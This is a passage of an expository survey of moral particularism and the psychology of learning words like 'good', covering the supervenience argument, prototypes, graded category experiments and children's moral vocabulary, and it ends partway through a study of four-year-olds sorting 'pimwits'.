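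They supported the fourth step by pointing to how people argue. We ask someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide to say what the difference is, and we ask someone who opposes contraception as unnatural why he doesn't object to spectacles. These challenges would make no sense if people could apply "wrong" without regard to descriptive similarities and differences between acts. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also thought it would be incredible that we apply "right" so consistently to certain acts, and to nothing else, if those acts shared no descriptive pattern.

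The argument has worried even those who reject it. Tsu published a reply in 2012, but in *Can the Canberrans’ Supervenience Argument Refute Shapeless Moral Particularism?* (2016) he wrote that he had still seen no compelling answer to the part about supervenience, and offered another reply.

### How a few examples can stand for one rule

Step 3 seems to ignore the problem that any finite set of cases fits many rules. Pettit had proposed a solution in *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990), where he distinguished instantiating a rule from exemplifying it. A red ball, a red brick and a red cup instantiate countless rules, including "red", "red or made of glass" and "red until next Tuesday". But a child who sees the three toys will be inclined to continue in one particular way, perhaps by picking out a red car. For her, and for everyone with the same inclination, the toys exemplify only one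 of the rules they instantiate. She doesn't have to survey the possible rules and choose one.

On Pettit's account, the child is following the rule that her inclination fits when nothing interferes. If the rule were whatever she went on to do, she could never make a mistake. In a dim room, for example, she might pick out a brown car and later find that this choice conflicts with the one she made in daylight, or with other people's choices. She then assumes that something interfered with one of them. People discover what counts as interference by looking into such conflicts and trying to resolve them.

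This is a good account of how someone can learn a rule without a definition, but the rule they learn depends on their own makeup as well as on the examples. The pupil who wrote 1000, 1004, 1008 had a different inclination, so the teacher's examples exemplified a different rule for him. With "red", normal eyes give nearly everyone the same inclination. With "good apple", the worker might be inclined to go by redness and the grower by firmness, even if neither is tired or standing in bad light. Looking for interference of that kind would not resolve their conflict, so they would have to discuss what the apples were for.

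Pettit and McDowell both think that people can extend a word from examples to new cases because they already respond in similar ways. They disagree about whether the things people respond to must also form a pattern that one can describe without mentioning those responses.

### Prototypes and family resemblance

Dancy replied to the charge about learning in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). As he described the charge, we learn moral concepts from instances, and only a generalist, who believes in moral principles, can allow for the similarities those instances would need to have. He argued that this conclusion does not follow. According to Tsu, he appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, which suggests that people learn most categories from the features of typical members rather than from a feature that every member shares.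 Someone could then learn "cruel" from typical acts of cruelty, even if some cruel acts had little in common with others.

The obvious objection is that resemblance to typical cases is also a pattern, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued about Wittgenstein's games. In Tsu's version of the argument, there are only four games. The first and second share a feature *F*₁, the second and third share *F*₂, and the third and fourth share *F*₃. No feature need be common to all four, but every game has *F*₁ or *F*₂ or *F*₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith called this a disjunctive commonality. Tsu allows that it is less trivial than the fact that every game is on the list of games. The three features might help someone classify a fifth game, which the list could not do.

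This commonality still wouldn't teach a learner which things are games. If *F*₁ is having a winner and a loser, then elections and lawsuits have it too, and she would have to call them games. She needs something that distinguishes games from everything else, and overlapping features don't guarantee that.

But some rules based on resemblance do provide it. Suppose that a thing is a game if, and only if, it has at least three of five features. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. A person could easily apply this rule to a new case, and might well learn it from examples. Rules that compare a case with a prototype are often of this sort, though they may give some features more weight than others. Dancy was therefore right that a learner can do without a shared feature, but games defined this way would not be shapeless in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's sense.

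Under the rule about three features out of five, each feature always counts in favour of an act. A slightly more complicated rule could count the same feature for or against an act, depending on the circumstances. For example, it might count returning a borrowed thing in favour of an act if the lender owned the thing, and against the act if he had stolen it. A learner would probably need more examples to pick up such a rule, because she would have to see both cases.

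Tsu takes a further reply from John Horty's work on defaults, which are generalisations that hold unless something defeats them. Someone who understands "bird" and is told that Tweety is one will infer that Tweety flies, then take this back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu argues that an account of concepts that mentions only what all birds share can't explain this inference, since not every bird can fly. That may be so, but the inference starts from knowing that Tweety is a bird, whereas the learner had to work out which animals are birds, or which acts are right. Defaults that go from an act's features to whether it is right or wrong might help her, such as "an act that causes pain is wrong unless the person agreed to it for her own benefit". But if she relies on a finite stock of these and knows when each one fails, she is again following a pattern.

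Lawton (2015), in *Rational Argument in Moral Philosophy*, thinks both sides are wrong to look for a theory of how particularists learn moral concepts. He recommends family resemblance as one alternative picture, which might free us from the assumption that there must be a theory to find. It may well do that for someone who is puzzled because of what they assume concepts have to be like, but it doesn't answer the more ordinary question of how a child who has seen ten cruel acts recognises an eleventh.

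### Patterns too long to learn

Jackson, Pettit and Smith conceded that the pattern in right acts might be enormously complex. Jay Garfield objected that any pattern people learn must be short and clear enough for them to learn it. Tsu asks why, if the pattern is that short and clear, nobody has been able to state it. No one has convincingly explained what unites games, let alone right acts, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith did not try to.

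Our failure to state a pattern is only weak evidence that we haven't learned one. Wittgenstein remarked that a person can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say. Hare's trappers knew where to set a trap and often couldn't explain why. English speakers can tell that a new sentence is ungrammatical, although nobody has written down a complete set of rules for English.

The length of a disjunction is also a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. If we write out "at least three of five features" using only "and" and "or", we get ten clauses joined by "or", one for each way of choosing three features from five. "At least ten of twenty features" gives 184,756 clauses, but the rule is just as easy to state and only a little more tedious to apply. A person who learned it would never need to think of the clauses one by one.

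Garfield's objection is much stronger against a disjunction that no shorter rule generates. Suppose acts differ in twenty yes-or-no features. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, kinds of act, and 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to sort them into right and wrong. For nearly all of these sortings, the shortest description is about as long as a list of every verdict. If the correct sorting were picked at random, a learner who had seen a thousand verdicts could only memorise them, and would have no better than an even chance of judging a new kind of act correctly.

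This exposes a gap between the third and fourth steps of the argument. Supervenience ensures that acts with exactly the same description get the same verdict, but a random assignment of verdicts to descriptions would also satisfy that condition. Supervenience alone therefore doesn't show that anybody could learn "right" from examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that a complete matching of descriptions with verdicts would not be a set of moral principles, partly because it would be massively disjunctive and full of irrelevant detail, and partly because it would not explain anything.

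The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step. People do better than chance with new cases, so they must be using something much shorter than a complete list. This part of the argument seems sound, and it counts against the view that competent speakers' verdicts follow no descriptive pattern at all.

### Could learners pick up an evaluative similarity?

A particularist might accept all this and say that right acts share an evaluative feature. Kicking a dog and leaving a friend off a guest list are both cruel, and perhaps a child learns to notice the cruelty. On this view the acts do have a common feature, but only people who use evaluative concepts can recognize it.

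Tsu's discussion of jade makes the suggestion less mysterious. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition, yet people apply the word "jade" to both and to nothing else. The two are far apart on a chemist's measure of similarity but might be close on another. Tsu asks Jackson, Pettit and Smith which measure they are using when they say that shapeless acts would be too dissimilar for us to group consistently. The question is fair, but jade is an easy case, because anyone who can't see the resemblance can memorise a list of two minerals.

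Jackson, Pettit and Smith thought that appealing to a purely evaluative similarity amounted to Moore's view, and Moore never explained how examples attach the word "good" to a simple property. If a child has to notice an equally simple property of cruelty, her learning seems just as mysterious.

The comparison is not quite accurate. As Väyrynen notes, Moore allowed that good things might have a descriptive shape, though he denied that goodness was a descriptive property. A particularist who denies that they have one takes a more extreme position than Moore did. McDowell also said more than Moore about how people come to agree in their verdicts. Borrowing from the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he traced this agreement to shared "routes of interest and feeling", including a sense of what is funny, what is outrageous and what counts as a rebuke.

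A child with the right interests and feelings might find it easy to see cruelty. She might imagine being the dog, or remember how it felt when other children left her out. These feelings explain how she learns so quickly from a few cases, but she still has to tell cruel acts from harmless ones by what she can see, hear and find out about them. If she does this reliably, then something in her gets from those facts to a verdict, even if it does so through pity.

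This also makes the argument less dependent on supervenience than its proponents supposed. Joseph Raz argued that we have no reason to believe value supervenes on descriptive features, because the principle explains nothing, and *The Truth in the Truth in Particularism* (Debbie Roberts, 2023) defends him. Even if Raz is right, people learn about acts before they judge them. The argument about learning needs to assume only that their verdicts depend on what they learn, and that they could report most of it without evaluative words. McDowell might reply that what we learn about an act often includes its cruelty. But if the child heard exactly the same descriptive story about two acts, it would be odd for her to call only one of them cruel.

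### Two senses of "pattern"

Much of the disagreement comes from two senses of the word "pattern". In the first sense, a pattern in right acts is any procedure that a finite mind could follow to get from a description of an act to a verdict. The procedure may be impossible for anyone to write down, and it may combine many features in ways that no one would guess. In the second sense, a pattern is a principle short enough for people to state, teach and cite in an argument. "Return what you borrow unless the lender stole it" is a pattern in both senses, while whatever enables someone to recognise a friend's handwriting is probably a pattern only in the first.

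The learning argument supports patterns in the first sense. A person has a limited brain and meets a limited number of cases, so if she can judge new ones, she does so by some finite procedure. It doesn't follow that the procedure is a short principle or resembles one. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (Leibowitz 2014) discusses a bolder claim by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, that the best explanation of practical wisdom is that a wise person has internalised "a finite and manageable set" of principles that together codify all of morality. The facts about learning give us a reason to accept "finite", but we would need other evidence to accept "manageable", perhaps from what people remember of the cases they have seen, or from how few examples they need.

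Dancy's main claim could therefore still be true. He denied that moral thought depends on a supply of suitable principles, and a procedure too complicated to state would not be a principle that anyone could consult. Tsu makes a related point with a simpler example. All acts of stealing and killing share the feature of being either stealing or killing, but pointing this out does not codify morality, because it doesn't explain what makes any of those acts wrong.

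McDowell's argument about the outsider is less convincing. If the insiders' verdicts follow from descriptive facts by a finite procedure, an outsider could in principle learn that procedure and predict the verdicts without seeing anything to admire or condemn. He might need far more examples than an insider, because he would lack the interests and feelings that make one way of continuing from the examples seem natural. Similarly, a person with no sense of humour might learn over many years which jokes make an audience laugh, even though not finding them funny would be a handicap.

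We can also learn less from the argument about rightness than about how people use the word "right". Its second step assumes that learners judge new cases correctly, but we can usually observe only that they agree with other competent speakers. Väyrynen similarly distinguishes what a group of users believe a word applies to from what it really applies to. In a slave-owning society the two differ, and a child who learned to use "right" exactly as her elders do would wrongly call slavery right.

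## What do people remember of a graded category?

Anyone who can judge new cases must remember something from old ones, though not necessarily a principle. Psychologists study what people remember by teaching them small invented categories or asking them to rate members of familiar ones, such as birds and trees. Apart from theories in which learners weigh the probabilities of rival rules, there are three main accounts. A learner may remember a prototype, a summary of the category's average member. She may remember many or all of the individual cases and compare new things with them. Or she may form an ideal, the value that would best serve the category's purpose, whether or not she has seen anything that reaches it.

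Most of the evidence comes from ratings. American students rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and psychologists call such a ranking the category's graded structure. They have found graded structure in almost every category they have studied, even strictly defined ones such as odd numbers.

### A new item scores 12

Suppose a learner has seen six items that vary on one dimension. The good ones scored 7, 8 and 9, and the poor ones scored 2, 3 and 4. She then sees an item that scores 12.

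If she has kept prototypes, she compares 12 with the average good score, 8, and the average poor score, 3. It is nearer to 8, so she calls it good. But she should think an 8 is the best example, and 12 a worse one than any of the good items she has seen. The poor item that scored 4 is just as close to the good prototype as 12 is.

If she has kept the cases, she adds up how similar the new item is to each of them. The usual formula makes similarity fall exponentially with distance, so that two items *d* points apart have a similarity of *e*^(−*cd*), where *c* determines how steep the fall is. The chance that she will call an item good is then

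*P*(good) = *S*(good) ÷ [*S*(good) + *S*(poor)]

where *S*(good) is its summed similarity to the good cases and *S*(poor) its summed similarity to the poor ones. With *c* = 1, the item that scores 12 gives

- *S*(good) = *e*⁻⁵ + *e*⁻⁴ + *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.0748
- *S*(poor) = *e*⁻¹⁰ + *e*⁻⁹ + *e*⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0005
- *P*(good) ≈ 0.0748 ÷ 0.0753 ≈ 0.993

She will almost certainly call it good, because it is more like the good items than the poor ones, though not much like any of them.

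That formula predicts which label she will choose, not how good an example she will think the item is. A natural measure of the second is *S*(good) alone, and 12 scores very low on it. The table compares 12 with the items she had already learned were good.

| Score | Distance from good prototype | Summed similarity to good cases | Chance of the label "good" | Rank if higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
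| 7 | 1 | 1.50 | 95.3% | 4th |
| 8 | 0 | 1.74 | 98.4% | 3rd |
| 9 | 1 | 1.50 | 99.3% | 2nd |
| 12 | 4 | 0.07 | 99.3% | 1st |

The chance that a case is labeled "good" stops rising at 9, because each step beyond 9 reduces its similarity to good cases and to poor cases by the same factor.

If she has formed the ideal "as high as possible", the new item is the best she has seen. But she can't tell from the six scores alone that higher is better without limit. If they measure the salt in a soup, the ideal might be 8, and a soup that scores 12 might be inedible. To form the right ideal, she would have to know what the scores measured, or see some examples that scored too high.

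### Diets and trees

In 1985, the American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied what predicts people's ratings of how good an example an item is of its category. He compared the item's similarity to other members, its closeness to the category's ideal, and how often people came across it as a member. Some of his categories were taxonomic, like birds, whose members mostly resemble one another. Others were goal-derived, such as foods to eat on a diet. The three factors tend to go together, since a common bird may also be an average one, so Barsalou used partial correlations, which measure how closely the ratings follow one factor after allowing for the others.

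In the taxonomic categories, similarity to other members was the strongest predictor, although ideals also had some influence. In the goal-derived categories, as Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) explain in *Tall is typical*, ideals had an influence but similarity to other members did not. The best food to eat on a diet has no calories, though hardly any food is calorie-free. The best clothing to wear in the snow is the warmest, such as a down jacket, rather than a garment of average warmth.

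Lynch and colleagues found that ideals could also matter more than averages in a taxonomic category. They asked 24 people who worked with trees around Chicago and 20 students to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 local species was. The students went almost entirely by familiarity, with a partial correlation of 0.88. They ranked the Amur maple first, while the experts ranked it 46th. Few of the students had heard of this species, and they presumably rated it highly because they knew about other maples.

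The experts preferred tall species (a partial correlation of 0.54) and gave low ratings to weed trees (−0.59), which have weak wood, make a mess or grow where nobody wants them. Similarity to other trees had a weaker effect, of about 0.35. The white oak came first. The eastern cottonwood, the tallest species on the list at 88 feet, came only 29th, probably because many of the experts regarded it as a weed. Weediness mattered most to the experts who maintained parks and had to clear up after the trees, and height had no reliable effect on their ratings. Both height and weediness affected the ratings of landscapers and taxonomists.

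People who look after trees have an obvious reason to prefer a tree that causes no trouble, but it is less clear why they would prefer a tall one. They may value the shade, though the experts rarely mentioned it. Lynch and colleagues suggested that height might matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs and other plants. If so, people can come to treat an extreme as the best example even when it serves no purpose for them.

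### The same lines with different neighbours

Levering and Kurtz (2006), in *The Influence of Learning to Distinguish Categories on Graded Structure*, tested this with categories that had no purpose. Students learned to sort lines on a screen into categories named with arbitrary letters, and saw after each answer whether they were right. They then rated each line from 1 to 7 on the question "How good an example is this of the category?"

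The main category consisted of five lines between 450 and 650 pixels long. In preliminary work, people who saw only these lines rated the middle one highest, as the prototype account predicts. In the main experiment, 94 students learned to tell these lines apart from a set of shorter ones. They rated the longest line highest, and their ratings rose by about 0.65 points from each line to the next longest. Another 64 students learned the same two categories together with a third, made up of even longer lines. They again rated the middle line as the best example, and the overall slope of their ratings across the five lines was close to zero.

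Nobody had told the students that longer was better. They may have marked down the lines near the boundary because they were less sure which category those lines belonged to. Levering and Kurtz therefore ran a second experiment with 117 students, in which large gaps separated the categories. These students sorted the lines almost perfectly, but those who had learned two categories still preferred the line farthest from the other category. Doubt about the labels can't explain this preference. When there were three categories, the students rated all the lines in the middle one about equally, so a category with neighbours on both sides doesn't always have a best example at its centre.

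A contrast can therefore produce something that looks like an ideal. *Learning-Based Constraints on Graded Structure in Category Representations* (Levering and Kurtz, 2007) compared the two using pictures of cylinders that varied in height and radius. People who only looked at one category rated its average member as most typical. People who learned to distinguish it from a second category rated the member farthest from that category as most typical. A third group never saw the second category but judged how well each cylinder performed a task, and they rated the best performers as most typical. The experimenters had designed the task so that the best performers were also the cylinders farthest from the second category, and the second and third groups' ratings formed a similar pattern.

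This matters for "good", because people usually learn it together with "bad" or "poor". A worker who has sorted firm apples from soft ones may think that the firmest apple is the best, even if he doesn't know why firmness matters. His ratings might match those of a worker who knows that customers want crunchy apples, until their tastes changed.

### "Typical", "a good example" and "good"

Psychologists have often measured typicality by asking "How good an example is this?" In 2011 Kim and Murphy argued that this question could give misleading results. An adult asked for "the best example" may think it means "the best one". When the tree experts gave the tree of heaven a low rating, for instance, some of them may have meant that it was a bad tree rather than an untypical one.

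Kim and Murphy ran a series of studies designed to avoid this confusion. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes report in *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* that Kim and Murphy found no evidence that adults regarded ideal members as representative. Adults consistently chose average members, even in categories based on a goal, which directly contradicts the usual interpretation of Barsalou's results.

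Foster-Hanson and Rhodes's studies partly support Kim and Murphy. They showed people five cheetahs, from the slowest to the fastest, and similar rows for seven other animals. Some people awarded a prize to the best cheetah, and others chose one to put in a book for somebody from another planet who wanted to learn about cheetahs. Adults picked faster cheetahs for the prize than for the book. They also expected an unknown cheetah to be more like the average one than the fastest. Children of five and six chose extreme animals for both purposes, so the distinction between a representative cheetah and the best one seems to develop with age.

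But adults didn't always prefer average animals. In another study, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes invented species that varied in one feature, such as the length of the snout. When participants learned that the feature helped the animal survive, for example by digging for food, those of all ages thought the animals with the most useful version were the most representative. Without that information, they didn't favor those animals, even when they saw a second species for comparison. This seems to conflict with the line experiments. One difference is that Levering and Kurtz's students had spent many trials learning to tell the categories apart, while these participants had only a brief introduction to the second species.

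The wording of the question affects which examples people choose, even when nothing in the category is useful or desirable. In *Ideals Aren't Always Typical*, Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006) taught 90 students to classify pictures of an octagon overlapping a square. For some students, the octagon was larger than the square in one category and smaller in the other. The students then chose between pairs of pictures. In some pairs, both pictures belonged to the category with the larger octagon, but one resembled the training pictures and the other exaggerated the difference in size. Students asked which was "a better example" strongly preferred the exaggerated picture. Those asked which was "more typical" were divided, and most consistently chose either the exaggerated picture or the familiar one.

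Kim and Murphy's explanation doesn't work well here. Nobody has a use for an octagon that is much larger than a square, so the students who preferred the exaggerated pictures can't have been choosing the more valuable object. "A good example" seems to have at least two readings apart from "a good one". It can mean a member that is like the others, or one that shows very clearly what makes something a member. Some of the disagreement about ideals probably arises because different experiments encouraged different readings.

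Kittur and colleagues also concluded that the students had learned both kinds of ranking at once, since everyone had the same training and only the later question differed. If so, a person may remember enough to answer either question, rather than keeping only an average or only an ideal.

### Learning from marks

In most of these experiments, people learned only which category an item belonged to. A teacher who marks essays or a grower who grades apples also indicates how good each one is. In *Improving Category Learning through Graded Classification*, Mason and Kurtz tested whether this extra information changes what people learn.

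In one experiment, 111 students learned to classify pictures of hexagonal "computer chips" that varied in size and brightness. Tesla chips were generally dark and large, and Fermi chips were generally light and small. About half the students named the type of each chip and learned whether they were right. The others also rated each chip as a very good, good or acceptable member of its type, and received feedback on that as well. By the end of training, the students who also rated the chips chose the right type 91 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the rest.

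The larger difference was in how the students made their decisions. A student could do fairly well by attending only to size or only to brightness. Among students whose approach was clear from their answers, 69 per cent of those who had received grades used both features, compared with 17 per cent of the others. Grades therefore seem to help learners notice that more than one feature counts, as we should expect, since a grade on a scale contains more information than a yes or a no.

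The students who sorted by a single feature had still learned something about the other one. Those who got only right-or-wrong feedback and went by brightness, for example, rated larger Tesla chips as more typical. A worker who grades apples by redness may similarly remember that the best ones were also firm. If someone then tells him that colour doesn't matter, he might be able to correct his grading without seeing all the apples again. The stored-case account can easily explain this, because his memory of an apple may include features he hasn't used for grading. If he had kept only the rule about redness, he couldn't correct his grading from memory.

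However, Mason and Kurtz graded the chips of each type by their distance from a central chip they had chosen. On scales of 1 to 9 for size and brightness, the best Tesla chip was at 2 on both. A chip at 1 on both would be even larger and darker, but it would be graded "good" rather than "very good". Because the grades measured resemblance to a chosen chip, the students weren't learning what made one chip more useful or valuable than another. The experiment is evidence of how people use graded feedback, but not of how they learn what the grades are for.

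### Scientists who don't care about the truth

Some words seem to have two sets of criteria, which may be another way values enter into what people learn. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that "scientist", "artist" and "friend" express "dual character concepts". One set of criteria for "scientist" is concrete, such as running experiments, analysing data and writing papers. The other is a value that these activities normally serve, the pursuit of empirical knowledge. Most scientists satisfy both, but someone might satisfy only one.

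Phillips and Plunkett (2023) describe the original evidence for dual-character concepts in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* Participants read about George, who runs experiments for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. On average, they agreed slightly that there is a sense in which he is a scientist, and also that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. They reacted differently to Laura, a pharmacist who cares only about her pay, agreeing that she was a pharmacist and rejecting the claim that she wasn't truly one. Knobe, Prasada and Newman inferred that "scientist" has a second, value-based criterion that "pharmacist" lacks.

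This second criterion differs from being good at the job. If George designs excellent experiments, colleagues might reasonably call him a good scientist but deny that he is a true one. Someone learning "scientist" from labelled cases would therefore have to discover which value belongs to the concept, as well as what scientists do and what makes them good at it.

Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual character concepts are a special class. They ran three studies, each with 100 participants who rated their agreement from 0 to 100. In the first, they wrote new stories for words that were supposed to have only concrete criteria. In one story, Laura translates a book so badly that its table of contents lists the wrong titles and page numbers. For these stories, people tended to agree both that there was a sense in which the word applied (55 on average) and that it did not truly apply (62). Knobe,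 Prasada and Newman had taken this pattern to be distinctive of dual character concepts.

The second study did the reverse. Darryl is a soldier who picks fights with his comrades and takes criticism badly, which makes him a poor soldier by several standards. People still agreed that he was a soldier and rejected the claim that he really wasn't. A defender of dual character concepts can reply that getting on with comrades is not the value that matters for "soldier". Phillips and Plunkett accepted this possibility, so their third study used the original stories.

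In one of these, Greg paints whatever is fashionable to make money and doesn't care about its aesthetic value. Phillips and Plunkett varied only who was discussing such people and why. Greg's indifference to art was relevant when artists in a café were gossiping about whether he counted as an artist, but not when tax lawyers were deciding which of them should handle his case. Across ten words, in settings like the café, agreement averaged 54 that the word applied and 49 that it did not. In settings like the law firm, the averages were 59 and 42. The change was modest, but it made responses to the supposedly special words more like responses to ordinary ones.

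Phillips and Plunkett also found that averages had hidden large differences between the words. For the original stories, people mostly denied that the supposed comedian and mentor deserved the name, and mostly agreed that the artist and the criminal did. People clearly agreed with both statements only for "friend". Phillips and Plunkett think we associate many criteria with most words, and that a conversation makes some of them more relevant than others. If they are right, we don't need a separate kind of concept.

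The results are strong evidence against using that pattern of answers to pick out a special class of concepts, but weaker evidence against the idea that concepts can include values. The faulty table of contents does not serve its purpose, so perhaps many ordinary nouns have a purpose among their criteria, as von Wright thought "hammer" did. Knobe, Prasada and Newman also pointed out that "a true scientist" sounds natural while "a true table of contents" does not. Phillips and Plunkett suspect that people would accept the second phrase in the right setting, but they did not test this.

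On either view, a learner needs to know why somebody applied a label. Two people could both have seen Greg and remembered him accurately, yet have different ideas of what "artist" means. Someone who learned the word from tax files might conclude that artists are people who sell pictures, while someone who learned it from artists' conversations might think that caring about art is essential.

### What carries over to "good"

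Awarding a prize for the best cheetah is closer to ordinary uses of "good" than most of the other tasks are. People gave the prize to one of the fastest cheetahs, and they usually gave the prize for the best skunk to one of the stinkiest. On a scale where 5 was the most extreme, the average choice in the first study was 4.8 when the feature was attractive and 4.3 when it was unpleasant or dangerous to humans. Few people want a very smelly skunk, so this gives some support to Geach's view that the noun helps to determine what "good" means. But people who had no particular use for a skunk may have heard "the best skunk" as "the best example of a skunk", which would be the reverse of the mistake that Kim and Murphy described.

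In these experiments, the teacher also cannot be wrong. A chip is a Tesla because Mason and Kurtz decided it was, and a student who disagreed would not have learned the category. But when a teacher calls an act good, the learner can ask whether it really is. Remembering the labelled cases perfectly, or their average, would not answer that question. An ideal might help if it came from understanding what the labels were for, but one drawn only from the contrast with other cases would repeat any mistakes in the labels.

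It is also hard to see how remembered examples of apples could help anyone recognise a good knife, which is judged by different criteria. Goal-derived categories, which group things by purpose, are more promising. Children, pets and family heirlooms have little in common, but they are all things to save from a fire. People may be able to group good apples and good knives in the same way. But they would need to know the purpose first, and they often disagree about the purpose when judging acts and people.

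Words for character traits are closer to the moral uses of "good". Dancy hoped that prototypes could explain how people learn such words. But Lynch and colleagues cite several studies in which the most typical acts for a trait were extreme rather than average. In Foster-Hanson and Rhodes's example, someone who donates all her income may seem to represent "generous person" better than someone who donates 1 per cent. She may not be a better person, though, if her children then go hungry. A child who learns "generous" only by contrast with "mean" might take her as the model, as the students did with the longest line. A child who also learns to distinguish generosity from recklessness might prefer someone who gave less. Two teachers could therefore give their pupils different ideas of the best case, even if neither ever mislabelled an example.

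## How do children come to use "good" and "bad"?

Unlike the adults in those experiments, children still have to learn the word "good". Their first graded examples are the reactions of people around them. By their first birthday, infants both help and hit other people, and they come to do both more often. Their families respond with strong signals of encouragement and disapproval, according to Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) in *Moral Development*.

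### What families say

When 14 children aged two to five and their parents talked about moral matters, they often used "good" and "bad" to evaluate people's actions and character, and less often to point out a rule. They did not use "right" and "wrong", though American adults do in public conversation. A child may therefore hear the same word for a kind act and a tasty dinner. That could help her, because she already knows that people welcome a good dinner, but it could also suggest that good acts are simply the ones people enjoy.

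Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), in *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, searched transcripts of two children's talk at home for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean". Between the ages of two and a half and five, the children took part in 1,333 conversations about moral matters. They were usually active in these conversations, and talked mostly about other people's behaviour and character. They spoke mainly to give or ask for reasons, to express feelings, and to approve or disapprove. A child who asks why something was bad may find out which feature counted, whereas the worker with six apples had only the grades to go on. But the two children differed considerably, so neither is a safe guide to children in general.

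Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a different vocabulary on a much larger scale in *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*. They used 44 collections of transcripts from English-speaking families, with 384,695 utterances by children and 626,407 by their caretakers. They searched for about 2,000 words that a dictionary links to five areas of morality: care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity. Because some of these words have other meanings, such as "fair" for a place with rides, they asked adults which of 1,371 sentences were about morality and used the answers to classify the rest automatically.

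Care and harm made up over 95 per cent of one-year-olds' moral talk. Fairness and cheating passed 10 per cent by the age of six, while loyalty and betrayal never got above 2 per cent. Children talked about cheating more than their caretakers did, and they described things as not fair more often than as fair.

The most common words included "help", "hurt", "fair" and "dirty", so the study provides little evidence about "good" itself. It does suggest that a child can use concepts she already has to interpret a parent who calls an act bad. If she can already say that somebody got hurt, she can plausibly guess that the hurt made the act bad. She may be wrong, since a dentist can hurt her without doing anything bad.

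Transcripts record what children say, which may be more or less than they understand. A child who says "that's bad" may only be repeating what her father said about the same act yesterday. Better evidence comes from asking children about cases where adults allow a harmful act or forbid a harmless one. Dahl and Srinivasan report that three- and four-year-olds typically say it would be wrong to hit someone even if there were no rule against it and adults had given permission. So by that age, children are not just repeating the verdicts of people in charge.

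### Finding the good picture

Rhine and colleagues tested understanding more directly by showing 50 children aged two to six 12 sets of four pictures. Each set included one good activity, one bad activity, or only neutral ones. The youngest children found the good and bad pictures no more often than chance. Performance rose steadily with age, and children near six got almost everything right. From about two and a half, children found the bad pictures more easily than the good ones.

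Rhine and colleagues suggested that children learn "bad" first because their early upbringing is better suited to teaching it than "good". This is plausible because an adult who shouts "bad!" when a child pulls the cat's tail makes it fairly clear which act she means, whereas a child who plays quietly for an hour may hear nothing, or hear "good girl" without knowing what it refers to. But the result may also come from the choice of pictures. A child could reasonably think that several pictures in a set were good, since there is nothing wrong with a neutral activity, while a single bad activity among three harmless ones is easier to spot.

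Toddlers' vocabularies don't show the same order. Nencheva, Tamir and Lew-Williams (2023), in *Caregiver speech predicts the emergence of children's emotion vocabulary*, used parents' reports of which of 680 words their children said. The reports covered 5,520 children aged 16 to 30 months, who on average began to say positive and negative words at about the same age. This makes it less likely that children generally learn unfavourable words first. But it doesn't contradict the picture study, because a child can say "good" before she can pick out good activities, and an average over many words may not hold for "good" and "bad".

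### Learning a word from its surroundings

A child may also learn a word's valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant it is, from the words that come with it. If a parent describes a wonderful birthday present and adds that Rosa was happy, "wonderful" and "birthday" are clues that "happy" means something nice. Nencheva and colleagues found that toddlers were more likely to say an emotion word if they already said other words of similar valence. They point out that the learning could go in either direction, so "sad" could also help a child learn "cry".

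For such clues to be useful, pleasant words must tend to appear near other pleasant words. In *Emotional Words, Emotional Contexts*, Dong, Mak and colleagues checked this in 103,541 stories that children aged 7 to 13 had entered for a BBC writing competition. They compared adults' ratings of each word's pleasantness with the average rating of the words near it, up to five on each side. The correlation was 0.46 and similar at every age. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation in pleasantness, so nearby words give a child a real but unreliable clue.

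The same team then tested whether children use the clue. In their experiment, 120 children aged 7 to 11 read the diary of an alien who mixed invented adjectives into its English (*How do children learn new words via reading emotional narratives?*, 2025, conference version). Each child saw 15 of these words, and each word appeared in two short entries, twice per entry. One entry described a "lenful" argument with a classmate whose lenful words were hurtful, and another described winning a "merous" prize for writing.

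Afterwards the children saw each invented word alone and judged whether its meaning was positive, neutral or negative. They were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They got 42 per cent of the negative words right and 34 per cent of the positive ones. They did far better when they could see the diary entry again and had to suggest an English word with the same meaning. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), their suggestions averaged 3.3 for the negative entries and 7.3 for the positive ones.

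Dong and colleagues conclude that the valence of the context is an effective cue for learning words. The scores suggest only that children of this age can easily tell from a sentence whether an unknown word is favourable, and that they remember very little of this after four encounters. Children encounter "good" thousands of times, so a weak effect could add up. But the experiment doesn't show that it does, and its participants were much older than children who are first learning "good".

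Even if this kind of learning works perfectly, it teaches only part of what a child needs. She could know that "lenful" is an unpleasant thing to call an argument without being able to tell which arguments are lenful. Urmson's worker could fill boxes X, Y and Z correctly without knowing which held the best apples. A child who had learned "good" only from its surroundings would have the opposite problem, because she would know which box was best but not which apples to put in it.

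### Tall pimwits

Children can decide which things a word describes without anyone labelling examples for them, at least for words like "tall". Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, showed four-year-olds nine pink cylinders with faces, from 1 to 9 inches high, and called them "pimwits". Without saying how tall a tall pimwit was, they asked each child to put the tall pimwits in a red circle, and recorded the shortest one the child chose.

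Other children saw the same nine pimwits with four extra objects. In two of the groups, the extra objects were short, silver and dumbbell-shaped. The experimenters called them "tulvers" for one group and "pimwits" for the other. The study included 80 children in five groups of 16.

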